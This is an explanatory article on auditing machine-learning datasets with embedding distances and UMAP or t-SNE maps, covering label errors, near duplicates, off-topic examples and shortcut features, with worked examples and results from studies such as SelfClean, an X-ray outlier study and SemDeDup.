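# Using representation maps to find mislabeled data and shortcut features

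## What is a representation map, and which data faults could it show?

A representation map arranges a dataset so that examples a neural network treats as similar are close together. The network turns each example, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into a list of numbers called its representation, or embedding. The map consists of the distances between these lists. Methods such as UMAP and t-SNE can flatten it into a picture, but it doesn't have to be drawn.

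People inspect these maps to find mistakes in datasets. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) cites an evaluation of ten heavily used benchmark datasets that found an average of 3.4% of test labels were wrong. Datasets also contain duplicates, irrelevant items, and cues that reveal the answer. Nobody can check a million examples by hand, so an auditor needs a short list of suspect examples, and a map is one way to make it. Two other ways are confident learning, which compares the labels with a classifier's predictions, and influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example affects a model's behaviour.

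### From a photograph to a list of numbers

Suppose we have six photographs for training a classifier to separate waterbirds from landbirds, the running example in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). An encoder (the network that produces the representations) returns just three numbers for each photograph, with values made up for this illustration.

| Photo | What it shows | Recorded label | Representation |
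|---|---|---|---|
| A | Duck on a lake | Waterbird | (9, 1, 0) |
| B | Photo A, slightly cropped | Waterbird | (8, 1, 0) |
| C | Gull over the sea | Waterbird | (7, 2, 2) |
| D | Sparrow among trees | Landbird | (1, 9, 0) |
| E | Owl among trees | Waterbird | (2, 7, 2) |
| F | Scanned shop receipt | Landbird | (1, 1, 9) |

Real encoders return far more numbers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) describes the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The model adds one extra vector, the class token, that belongs to no patch. Its layers mix information among all these vectors, and the final state of the class token represents the whole picture. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) built a large encoder of this type at Meta, with patches 16 pixels wide and 4,096 numbers per vector. It cuts a photograph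 256 pixels square into 256 patches and represents the whole photograph as one point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Text goes through a similar process. A language model splits a passage into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) append an end-of-text marker and keep the last layer's vector for that marker, which can draw on every token before it. This vector has 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

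To compare two vectors, researchers usually look at the angle between them and ignore their lengths. Cosine similarity multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Gröger and colleagues convert it into a distance between 0 and 1 with (1 − sim) / 2. For the duck A and the sparrow D, the products are 9, 9 and 0, which add up to 18. Each vector has length √82, so the similarity is 18/82, or 0.22, and the distance is 0.39. The duck and its cropped copy have a similarity of 0.9999 and a distance of almost zero.

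An example's nearest neighbour is the other example at the smallest distance from it. The duck's nearest neighbour is its copy, and the sparrow's is the owl, 0.025 away. The receipt has no close neighbour, because the nearest photographs, C and E, are both 0.30 away.

### What an encoder keeps and what it drops

A different encoder would give the same six photographs a different map, because training determines which differences between examples survive in the vector.

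Training with labels rewards an encoder only for telling the classes apart. Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, call the result supervision collapse. They trained an encoder on some of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, then looked up the nearest neighbours of pictures from classes it had not been trained on. Only 5% of the matches came from the right class. A knot was matched with gila monsters, and a screw with buckeyes. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case, neural collapse, in which the vectors of each class shrink to the class average and all other information about each example is lost. This is a problem for an auditor whose encoder was trained on the labels being checked. Trained that far on the six photographs, an encoder would place the owl with the duck, since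 both are labeled "waterbird", and the map would no longer show the mistake.

Self-supervised encoders learn without labels, so wrong labels cannot distort their maps. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it or shifting its colours, then trains the network to give the two copies more similar vectors than it gives to different photographs. DINO, the method behind DINOv3, trains one network to match another's output on different crops of the same picture. The choice of alterations can still distort the map, because training pushes the encoder to ignore whatever differs between the copies.

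An experiment by Gröger and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. They planted faults in STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, and ranked the suspected faults with SelfClean, their distance-based method, using three encoders. The scores below are average precision, where 100% means that every fault ranks above every sound example.

| Encoder | Off-topic examples | Near duplicates | Label errors |
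|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels on ImageNet | 1.6% | 24.6% | 63.0% |
| Self-supervised on ImageNet | 13.7% | 6.1% | 69.5% |
| Self-supervised on STL-10 itself | 27.4% | 47.1% | 24.8% |

No encoder scores best on every kind of fault. The label-trained encoder does well on label errors, but its labels came from ImageNet, not from the tampered dataset. ImageNet also closely resembles STL-10, which gives this encoder an advantage it would not have on X-rays, for example. Changing the image alterations used in training moved the scores about as much as changing the encoder did. Retraining the STL-10 encoder without colour and size changes raised the score for near duplicates to 67.2% and lowered the score for off-topic examples to 4.2%.

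A language model can also serve as an encoder, even if nobody trained it for that. Its hidden activations are the vectors it computes on the way to predicting the next token. To turn them into a representation of a passage, a user picks a layer and either averages the vectors over all tokens or keeps only the last token's vector. *ReverseEOL* (2026) notes that the last token's vector is biased towards predicting what comes next rather than capturing the passage's meaning. Each layer gives a different map. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, and in nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%.

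Text encoders handle negation poorly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a negation of it. Eight of nine encoders scored the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was (one gave the negation 0.96 and the paraphrase 0.88), and the ninth scored them equal. Results were better across all the pairs that people had rated as very similar, where the paraphrase was closer 77% of the time. For pairs rated one step lower, it was closer about half the time. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a longer sentence about Fulbright grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a light rewording, which rose to 0.98 when one of the two was negated. When a label depends on a "not", close neighbours may therefore have opposite labels that are both correct.

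### Four faults and the traces they leave

A label error is an example whose recorded label is wrong, like the owl marked as a waterbird. It shows up on the map as a close neighbour with a different label: the sparrow is 0.025 away, while the nearest photograph that shares the owl's label, the gull, is at 0.22. The distances show that the labels of D and E conflict, but not which one is wrong. Having many correctly labeled landbirds around the owl would help settle this, as would looking at the picture. Deciding what counts as wrong also requires a standard. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on photographs of skin diseases, counted a diagnosis as an error only if it was clearly wrong, since an unlikely diagnosis may still be correct.

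Near duplicates are two examples that show the same thing with small differences. Photos A and B are near duplicates, and the distance between them on the map is close to zero. Near duplicates do the most harm when one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, because the model can then get the test example right by remembering the training copy.

An off-topic example, like the receipt, is in the dataset by mistake and tends to appear on the map far from other examples. A photograph of a very rare bird might be just as isolated, but it belongs in the dataset. Gröger and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of off-topic examples, though they acknowledge that the same search may find them.

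Shortcut features are harder to find because no single example is faulty. A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the task is about. In the toy dataset, the cue is the scenery. The duck, its copy and the gull are all over water, the sparrow is among trees, and all four labels are correct. A classifier that ignored the birds and detected only water would label all four correctly. The fault is in the pattern across the photographs, and in a real dataset that pattern may run through thousands of correctly labeled examples.

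On the map, the pattern would appear as two groups, water scenes and woodland scenes. An encoder that correctly separated waterbirds from landbirds would produce the same two groups. The invented vectors fit an encoder whose first number tracks water just as well as one whose first number tracks webbed feet. A seventh photograph, of a duck walking through a wood, could distinguish the two encoders. If the duck lands beside the sparrow, the map is grouping the photographs by scenery.

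Good scores on an ordinary test set do not expose shortcuts, because the test data are drawn in the same way as the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut feature as one that helps on such test data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network on pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing once the positions changed. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and did surprisingly badly at new hospitals.

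Shortcuts can come from real patterns in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, or from how the data was collected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives an example of the second kind, in which only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

### How to score a list of suspects

Most methods for finding faulty examples rank examples from most to least suspicious, and a person checks from the top. Near duplicates are not counted here because methods rank them as pairs, so the two faults are the owl E and the receipt F. A method might return the order E, C, F, A, B, D.

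Precision at k is the share of the first k examples that are true faults. Here it is 100% at k = 1, 50% at k = 2 and 67% at k = 3.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty example ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Two faulty and four sound photographs make eight pairs. The owl ranks above all four sound photographs and the receipt ranks above three, so AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. Ranking at random would give 50% on average.

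Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a faulty example appears. The owl is at rank 1 (precision 1/1) and the receipt is at rank 3 (precision 2/3), which gives 83%. On a long list, guessing scores about the share of examples that are faulty, so an average precision means little without that share. A score of 39% is respectable for a rare fault, but only slightly better than guessing if 32% of the examples are faulty.

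The measures can favor different rankings. The order C, E, F, A, B, D has an AUROC of 75% but puts a sound photograph first, whereas E, C, A, B, F, D has an AUROC of only 62.5% but puts a real fault first. The same thing happened in *CleanPatrick*, where off-topic images make up 4% of the dataset. Several classical outlier detectors reached an AUROC of 76% to 77%, against 67% for SelfClean, but SelfClean had more true faults in its top 100, with 52. An auditor with time to check only a hundred images should therefore prefer SelfClean, despite its lower AUROC.

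### Planted errors and natural ones

All of these scores require someone to know which examples are faulty. The easier way to know is to plant the faults, for instance by changing 5% of the labels at random. A researcher can do this to any dataset, choose what share of the labels to change, and record which ones changed. It takes more work to have people search for the mistakes that are already there.

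Randomly changed labels are an easier test than human mistakes. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) changed 5% of the labels in a set of tweets, either at random or by substituting labels that human annotators had given. They then measured a model's loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. The random changes stood out with high losses, while the human mistakes overlapped heavily with the correct labels. Human errors depend on the text, so a model can learn them as part of the task. Among the birds, a random change might label the gull a landbird. A hurried annotator is more likely to label the duck in the wood a landbird, and an encoder that relies on scenery would also place it among landbirds. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for two standard image datasets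 and also found that human errors posed challenges that synthetic errors do not.

Natural errors may also cluster. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses labels from automatic rules, and these labels are wrong especially where the rules cover the data badly. Clustered errors of the same kind have neighbours with the same wrong label, unlike a lone planted error, whose neighbours are correctly labeled.

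SelfClean detected randomly planted label errors better than natural ones. With encoders trained on each dataset, its AUROC for planted errors was 91% on STL-10 and 71% on a set of skin photographs. For the natural label errors in *CleanPatrick*, also a set of skin photographs, it was 58%. The datasets differ too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the kind of error.

Neither test has a perfect list of the errors in its data. *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark for label-cleaning methods, notes that a dataset with planted errors still contains its original undiscovered ones. These count as correct labels, so a method is penalized for finding them. With natural errors, what counts as an error depends on the judges. Three experienced dermatologists rechecked a sample for *CleanPatrick*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for near duplicates but only 0.42 for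 label errors.

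## What can a person see on a two-dimensional map?

Islam and Fleischer (2024), in *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets Using UMAP*, searched by eye for naturally occurring faults in three public X-ray collections. They flattened the collections' representation maps into pictures and opened the images that sat apart from the rest. In a collection that should hold only frontal chest X-rays, they found 92 taken from the side. Other researchers argue that these pictures distort the data so badly that nobody should rely on them. Much of that dispute is about how the flattening works.

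### How t-SNE and UMAP draw the picture

t-SNE, which dates from 2008, starts from the distances in the full representation. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps. For each example i, the method turns the distances d to all other examples into shares that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

Close examples get large shares and distant ones get almost nothing. The value σᵢ controls how fast the shares fall with distance. t-SNE chooses σᵢ separately for each example so that all have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, called the perplexity, typically between 5 and 50.

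For the six photographs in the waterbird example, with a perplexity of 2 and straight-line distances, the duck A's shares are 61% for the cropped copy and 38% for the gull. The scanned receipt F has no close neighbours, but its shares must still add up to 100%, so the gull and the owl get half each.

t-SNE then averages the two shares for each pair (i's share for j and j's for i) and scales the results so that they add up to 1 over the whole dataset. Call these values P. Next it places one point per example on a flat page and computes a matching set of values Q, in which a pair's value is proportional to 1 / (1 + distance²) on the page. Finally it moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch, Σ P log(P/Q). The penalty is heavy when two neighbours end up far apart and light when two unrelated examples end up close together.

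Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the shares, because the top and bottom of the fraction in their formula shrink by the same factor. Adding 10,000 to each squared distance among the six photographs would make them all almost equally far apart, between 100.0 and 100.7, but t-SNE would draw the same picture as before. Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that any t-SNE picture with clearly separated clusters could also have come from data with almost no separation. They built such a copy of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the pictures of the two datasets were hard to tell apart. Each cell's neighbours were in the same order in both datasets, and the picture depends on that order and hardly at all on how much nearer one neighbour is than another.

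McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced the other common method. UMAP links each example to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight p between 0 and 1. On the page, the closeness of two points is q = 1 / (1 + a·d²ᵇ), where d is now the distance on the page and a and b are settings. As Islam and Fleischer (2025) explain in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, the method moves the points to reduce

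Σ [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. In practice, UMAP pulls one linked pair together at a time, then pushes one of the two away from a few randomly chosen points. The steps shrink to zero during the run, which affects how tight the clusters look. When Islam and Fleischer kept the step size constant on a set of handwritten digits, the average distance between neighbours on the map rose from 0.56 to 1.71 for the same data.

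UMAP's clusters look more compact than t-SNE's because UMAP pulls points together more strongly, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by McInnes, one of UMAP's developers.

### What survives the flattening

Both methods aim to keep close neighbours together, and they partly succeed. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) mapped several collections of cells and compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average dissimilarity between the two lists was above 70%, a level at which two lists of 30 share fewer than 14 cells. They also ranked how close the cell types were to one another, and the rankings from the maps correlated at most 0.4 with those from the full data.

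Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this is the wrong thing to measure. They agree that most exact neighbours are lost, and in their own test the pictures preserved fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest. But a cell's neighbours in the t-SNE and UMAP pictures predicted its type correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. A neighbour in a t-SNE or UMAP picture is therefore usually a similar example, though often not one of the most similar. This makes the pictures good enough for recognising a group of related images, but less reliable for judging one particular pair.

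The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are much less reliable. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on artificial data whose true layout they knew. Two clusters came out about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other, because t-SNE adjusts σᵢ to the local density. They also made three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster and a perplexity of 50, the map showed the gaps well. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried did. When they ran t-SNE on 500 random points with no clusters, a perplexity of 2 produced what looked like dramatic clusters.

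t-SNE's treatment of outliers is more worrying for an auditor. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a finished t-SNE map of a large dataset, the gap between one point and the rest can't be much more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the point was in the original data. In practice, they seldom saw a gap above 0.2 times that width. When they tested 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary records. The receipt among the bird photographs shows how this can happen. Half of its shares belong to the gull and half to the owl, so t-SNE pulls it towards both. The proof covers only t-SNE, but in their smaller tests UMAP had some of t-SNE's other weaknesses, such as drawing very different maps of nearly identical data.

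Both methods also involve chance, so a second run can give a different picture. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 datasets. On some datasets, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run. But repeating the run doesn't catch every error. For a plain cloud of random points in three dimensions, every run gave almost the same picture, with the same false patches of high and low density. Adding 1% to 5% random noise to the data before each run, then taking each point's median position across runs, reduced this problem with little loss of quality on average.

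### What the X-ray pictures revealed

In the X-ray study, Islam and Fleischer's encoder was DenseNet-121, an image classifier trained on the everyday photographs of ImageNet. They removed its classification layer and gave UMAP the numbers that normally feed into that layer. The output of an encoder like this reflects the angle of a shot or bad damage to a file, but it generally doesn't distinguish one lung disease from another.

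The first collection, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 supposedly frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its map had two large clusters, one of X-rays taken from the front and one of X-rays taken from the back, with small islands around them. One island contained the side views. Most of the others each contained X-rays of only one patient, and one had 46 X-rays of one patient plus one of someone else. A bulge on one of the large clusters consisted of X-rays with dark borders.

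The second collection was CheXpert, from which they mapped 223,414 images. It includes side views by design, and these formed a separate large cluster. Four of the islands held corrupted images: 107 with blocky damage that bad compression can cause, 19 of pure noise, 53 with both blocky damage and a faulty brightness range, and 88 with vertical artifacts. These images make up about 0.1% of the collection. Rotated X-rays formed another group, close to the side views.

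The same approach failed at first on MURA, a collection of X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. A map of all 36,808 training images showed no separate clusters of corrupted files, and the body parts overlapped because an X-ray of a hand usually includes some wrist. So the researchers tried seeding, which means adding examples of the fault they were looking for. They mixed 100 chest X-rays from CheXpert into the 5,106 MURA images labeled "finger" and ran UMAP again. The added X-rays formed a small cluster that also contained two of MURA's own "finger" images. Both were chest X-rays from one patient, whose three other X-rays were labeled correctly.

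Seeding probably works because UMAP linked each image to about ten neighbours. With only two chest X-rays among thousands of finger images, most of their links would have to go to fingers. Adding a hundred more lets all of their links go to other chest X-rays. The drawback is that an auditor has to guess the fault in advance.

In another run, the researchers mapped MURA's finger and shoulder images together and looked for any that fell on the wrong side. They found the same two chest X-rays among the images labeled "finger", along with two images that were not proper X-rays. They then looked through one patient's records and found two more odd images, one of them an X-ray of some keys. Three images labeled "shoulder" showed legs.

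### Was it the encoder, UMAP or luck?

Islam and Fleischer also changed parts of the process and checked each time whether the 88 CheXpert images with vertical artifacts still formed a group. Two encoders trained on ImageNet kept most of them together. When they trained the same two designs on chest X-rays instead, the 88 images scattered through the main clusters. Retraining with a different loss function didn't bring the group back, and a publicly available chest X-ray encoder didn't group the images by artifact either. Supervision collapse would explain this, and it means an encoder that is better at the medical task can be worse for the audit.

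The researchers kept the ImageNet encoder and replaced UMAP in turn with PCA, t-SNE, and two newer relatives of UMAP, TriMap and PaCMAP, which are designed to preserve more of the overall layout. The 88 corrupted images were scattered in every case. Making t-SNE's attractive force four times stronger separated the front and back views better but did not bring the corrupted images together.

These comparisons are biased toward UMAP with an ImageNet encoder, because the 88 images were chosen as the test after that combination had grouped them. Another method might have grouped corrupted images that UMAP scattered, but the experiment could not have shown this. The researchers had also adjusted UMAP's minimum distance between points for CheXpert after finding that a smaller value separated the large clusters better.

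A bigger gap is that nobody counted the faults the maps missed, so the share of faults found is unknown. ChestX-ray14 may contain exactly 92 side views, or there may be hundreds more inside the two large clusters. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample from those clusters, or plant known faults and count how many ended up in islands. The study also doesn't report how many harmless islands the researchers opened, so the share of false alarms is unknown too.

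### Should anyone read these pictures by eye?

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used flattened maps to analyse data. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances, densities or how well two classes separate. Seventy-five of the papers used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for the unsuitable tasks. More than 40% of the 136 papers gave no reason for choosing their method. The misuse continued after well-known guides had warned against it. In interviews, some researchers described the two methods as "immune to criticism".

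Their conclusion about outliers relies partly on a user study in which people found outliers more easily with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. That seems to conflict with the fraud example, where PCA did better. The difference may be whether the outliers resemble one another. The ninety-two side views are each other's nearest neighbours, so they can form a separate cluster. A single unusual example has only ordinary neighbours, so t-SNE and UMAP place it among them. If so, a person looking at the map is likely to notice a fault that affected a whole batch of images but unlikely to notice a one-off mistake.

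Defenders of two-dimensional maps usually say the maps should only be used to find possible problems to test. De Bodt and colleagues compare a map to a microscope because it can reveal things nobody thought to look for, such as wrong labels, duplicates, or a strangely stretched cluster that appears because someone left the sample numbers in the data. They insist on a separate test afterwards. Lause and colleagues recommend the maps for quality control on the same condition, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) also warns against taking such findings at face value. Chari and Pachter reject even this limited use and call the maps counter-productive for exploring data.

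For the X-rays, opening the images guards well against false alarms. Anyone can see whether an image shows a chest from the side, so a meaningless island on the map takes a few minutes to check and leads to no false conclusion. This check doesn't catch faults that the map hides, because nobody opens an image in the middle of a large, ordinary-looking cluster. Software can help a little. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a package that flags places where a map has separated neighbours or pushed distant examples together, and an auditor could open those images too. An auditor could also skip the map and rank examples by their distances in the full representation.

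## How do distances between examples expose duplicates and wrong labels?

An auditor can sort examples by their distances in the full representation without looking at a map. SelfClean, a method by Gröger and colleagues, does this to find near duplicates, off-topic examples and label errors. It first trains a small encoder, without labels, on the dataset being inspected, including its faulty examples. The encoder represents each image as 192 numbers, and SelfClean uses the distances between these representations to produce a separate ranked list for each kind of fault.

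### Three rankings from one set of distances

To find near duplicates, SelfClean computes the distance between every pair of images and sorts the pairs from closest to furthest. The six photographs in the waterbird example make 15 pairs, and the duck and its cropped copy come first.

SelfClean uses single-linkage clustering to find off-topic examples. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the method repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members. The duck and its copy merge first. The gull joins them at a distance of 0.024, and the sparrow merges with the owl at 0.025. These two groups merge at 0.22, and the scanned receipt joins last, at 0.30. SelfClean then goes through the merges from last to first and ranks the smaller cluster ahead of the larger one at each merge, which puts the receipt at the top of the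 list.

For label errors, SelfClean looks up two distances for each image: d_same, to the nearest image with the same label, and d_other, to the nearest image with a different label. The score is

s = d_other² / (d_same² + d_other²)

and low scores are suspicious. An image with d_same = 0.30 and d_other = 0.10 scores 0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.10. If the two distances were swapped, it would score 0.90. The six photographs score as follows.

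| Photo | Recorded label | d_same | d_other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, sparrow | Landbird | 0.44 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| E, owl | Waterbird | 0.22 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| F, receipt | Landbird | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| C, gull | Waterbird | 0.024 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| B, copy of the duck | Waterbird | 0.00005 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| A, duck | Waterbird | 0.00005 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

The owl's wrong label gets a very low score, but the sparrow's correct label scores even lower. The only other image labeled "landbird" is the receipt, so the sparrow has no similar image with the same label. Adding a second correctly labeled sparrow at a distance of 0.01 would raise the first sparrow's score to 0.86 and leave the owl's at about 0.01. The score works only when there are several good examples of each class nearby.

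Normally a person checks each list from the top. SelfClean also has an automatic mode, which fits a curve to the scores of ordinary examples and flags any score that is improbably low under that curve. The user supplies a rough guess at the share of faulty examples and a threshold for how unlikely a score must be to get flagged. The number of flagged examples depends heavily on the threshold but hardly at all on the guess.

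### What SelfClean found

To test SelfClean, Gröger and colleagues first added rotated, shrunken or blurred copies of some images to STL-10, the set of everyday photographs, increasing its size by 5%. SelfClean's average precision for these near duplicates was 44%. Two older methods that compare pixels scored 0.2% or less, since rotating a picture changes nearly all of its pixels.

The same test on about 16,000 X-rays of different body parts had an average precision of only 0.4%. AUROC was still 98.5%, but a high AUROC means little for pairs because there are so many of them. The images form about 130 million pairs, so a planted duplicate that ranks above 98.5% of them still has about two million pairs above it. Some of the top-ranked pairs were real duplicates not listed in the dataset's records, and others were X-rays taken in the same standard pose.

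Medical experts checked the two skin datasets for natural faults, and paid crowd workers checked the other two. They reviewed the top 50 entries in each list and 50 random ones, without knowing which were which. The table gives the share of the top 50 they confirmed as faults, with the random sample's share in brackets.

| Dataset | Near duplicates | Off-topic examples | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
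| DDI (skin) | 12% (0%) | 12% (8%) | 22% (32%) |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | 100% (0%) | 14% (4%) | 54% (12%) |
| ImageNet | 92% (0%) | 62% (48%) | 36% (0%) |
| Food-101N | 100% (0%) | 24% (4%) | 72% (34%) |

SelfClean is best at finding near duplicates. DDI has only 656 carefully curated images, so there may have been few duplicates to find. The off-topic results are the weakest. Those for ImageNet are hard to interpret because the workers called almost half of the randomly chosen images irrelevant, which suggests that they understood the question very broadly.

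The automatic mode estimated how common each fault was in several datasets. Near duplicates made up 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k, which comes from two online skin atlases, and 3.9% of PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images. For ISIC-2019, another skin dataset, the paper's main text gives 5.4% but its appendix gives 3.6%. These figures exclude pairs already recorded in the datasets as showing the same patient or lesion. Many duplicates in web-collected datasets arose because a crawler saved the same illustration from several pages, or saved both an image and its thumbnail. The estimates depend on the automatic threshold. The experts confirmed all of the top 50 pairs in Fitzpatrick17k, but the estimate covers 2,446 cases, and the lower-ranked ones are less certain.

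The datasets' own records can also be wrong. SelfClean seemed to do poorly on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs of skin lesions. Its ranking matched the recorded lesion numbers with an average precision of 10%. Three dermatologists then looked at the 200 top-ranked pairs and all agreed that 56 were duplicates. In 32% of those, the recorded lesion numbers were wrong.

SelfClean's automatic mode flagged less than 1% of most datasets as off-topic. In CheXpert, it flagged six of 223,414 chest X-rays. Islam and Fleischer looked at a UMAP plot of a collection with the same name and size and found 267 corrupted images. Gröger and colleagues count images spoiled by device malfunctions as off-topic, so SelfClean should have caught many of these. The threshold may have been too strict, or the encoder may not have separated the corrupted images from the rest.

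The clustering method's performance can depend heavily on the encoder, which could also matter here. When Gröger and colleagues planted X-rays among the STL-10 photographs and used an encoder trained with labels on ImageNet, AUROC for detecting the off-topic examples was 11%, far worse than guessing. The encoder probably placed the X-rays so close together that they merged first and became the large cluster, which the photographs then joined one by one, as outliers would. With an encoder trained on the mixed dataset, AUROC was 98%.

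To see how removing the flagged images affected test scores, the researchers trained two simple classifiers on 100 random splits of each dataset. One copies the labels of the nearest training images, and the other, a linear classifier, draws a straight boundary between classes. On Fitzpatrick17k, cleaning the test set lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's median score by 4.1 points and the linear classifier's by 0.6. The nearest-neighbour score fell further because that classifier can label a test image correctly just by finding its copy in the training set. On the other four datasets, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +1.2 points. Scores can rise because removing a wrongly labeled test image stops a correct prediction from counting as a mistake. Cleaning the training set as well changed the medians by between −0.7 and +0.4 points. On these datasets, cleaning therefore mainly made the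 test scores more reliable and barely improved the classifiers.

Gröger and colleagues don't recommend deleting everything the method flags. Two photographs of one lesion taken a year apart, for example, may have been included on purpose. For test sets, they want a person to confirm each fault, and they advise against changing the labels because the auditor could bias the test towards a particular model.

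### Duplicates among hundreds of millions of images

Comparing every pair of examples becomes impractical as a dataset grows. CheXpert's 223,414 images make 25 billion pairs. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) wanted to remove duplicates from LAION-440M, a set of 440 million captioned web images. Comparing every pair would have required about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons.

One study removed duplicate images by first computing a representation of each image with CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It then sorted the images into 50,000 clusters and compared only images in the same cluster, which cut the number of comparisons to about 4.6 × 10¹². Two images counted as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. The method keeps the image in each group of duplicates that is least similar to the cluster's centre and deletes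 the rest. It ignores the captions and misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

Half of the images in LAION-440M had a duplicate with a similarity of at least 0.97, even though the dataset's makers had already removed images with the same web address. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Many other duplicates were product photographs that several shops had used with slightly different borders or colours.

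The researchers then trained new CLIP models on the remaining data and tested how well they recognised ImageNet's classes without further training. Deleting 37% of the data didn't reduce accuracy, and deleting 50% reduced it by less than half a percentage point. Deleting the same amounts at random reduced accuracy much more, so SemDeDup had picked out images that added little. Each model went through its dataset 32 times, so halving the data also halved the training time. Deleting 37% of the data improved performance on about 20 of 30 test tasks.

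Some of the deleted images were not duplicates, though. To delete 50%, they had to lower the similarity threshold to about 0.88, where the method starts to match different photographs of similar things. Photographs of two golden retrievers in different parks may add little for a model learning to recognise dogs, but neither is an error in the dataset.

SemDeDup is now a standard tool. NVIDIA includes it in its software for preparing text data, and *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using the approach to remove about 30% of a large video collection, keeping the highest-resolution copy of each video. The Cosmos team also used the representations and clusters to build a search engine for the collection, which helped them debug the data.

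Choosing the similarity cut-off causes the most trouble. *CuraWeb* (2026), a method for filtering web text, gives 0.95 as a typical value but argues that a fixed cut-off deletes too many useful documents. It instead uses weighted votes for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00. Text encoders also handle negation poorly, which adds to the risk of deleting useful text. One encoder gave the headline about polar bear DNA and its negation a similarity of 0.96, so a cut-off of 0.95 would treat the two opposite statements as duplicates and delete one.

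Deletion can also affect groups of people unequally. *FairDeDup* (Slyman et al., 2024) modified SemDeDup to reduce this effect. Models trained on the resulting data scored better on two tests of fairness across groups and maintained their general performance.

### Using more neighbours

SelfClean's label score depends on just two neighbours, so one wrong label nearby can distort it. Other methods count how many of an example's k nearest neighbours have a different label. This works if nearby examples usually have the same true label and most of their recorded labels are correct.

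Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random and an example's five nearest neighbours all belong to its true class. The chance that at least three of the five have wrong labels is only 0.9%. If 40% of labels are wrong, that chance rises to 32%.

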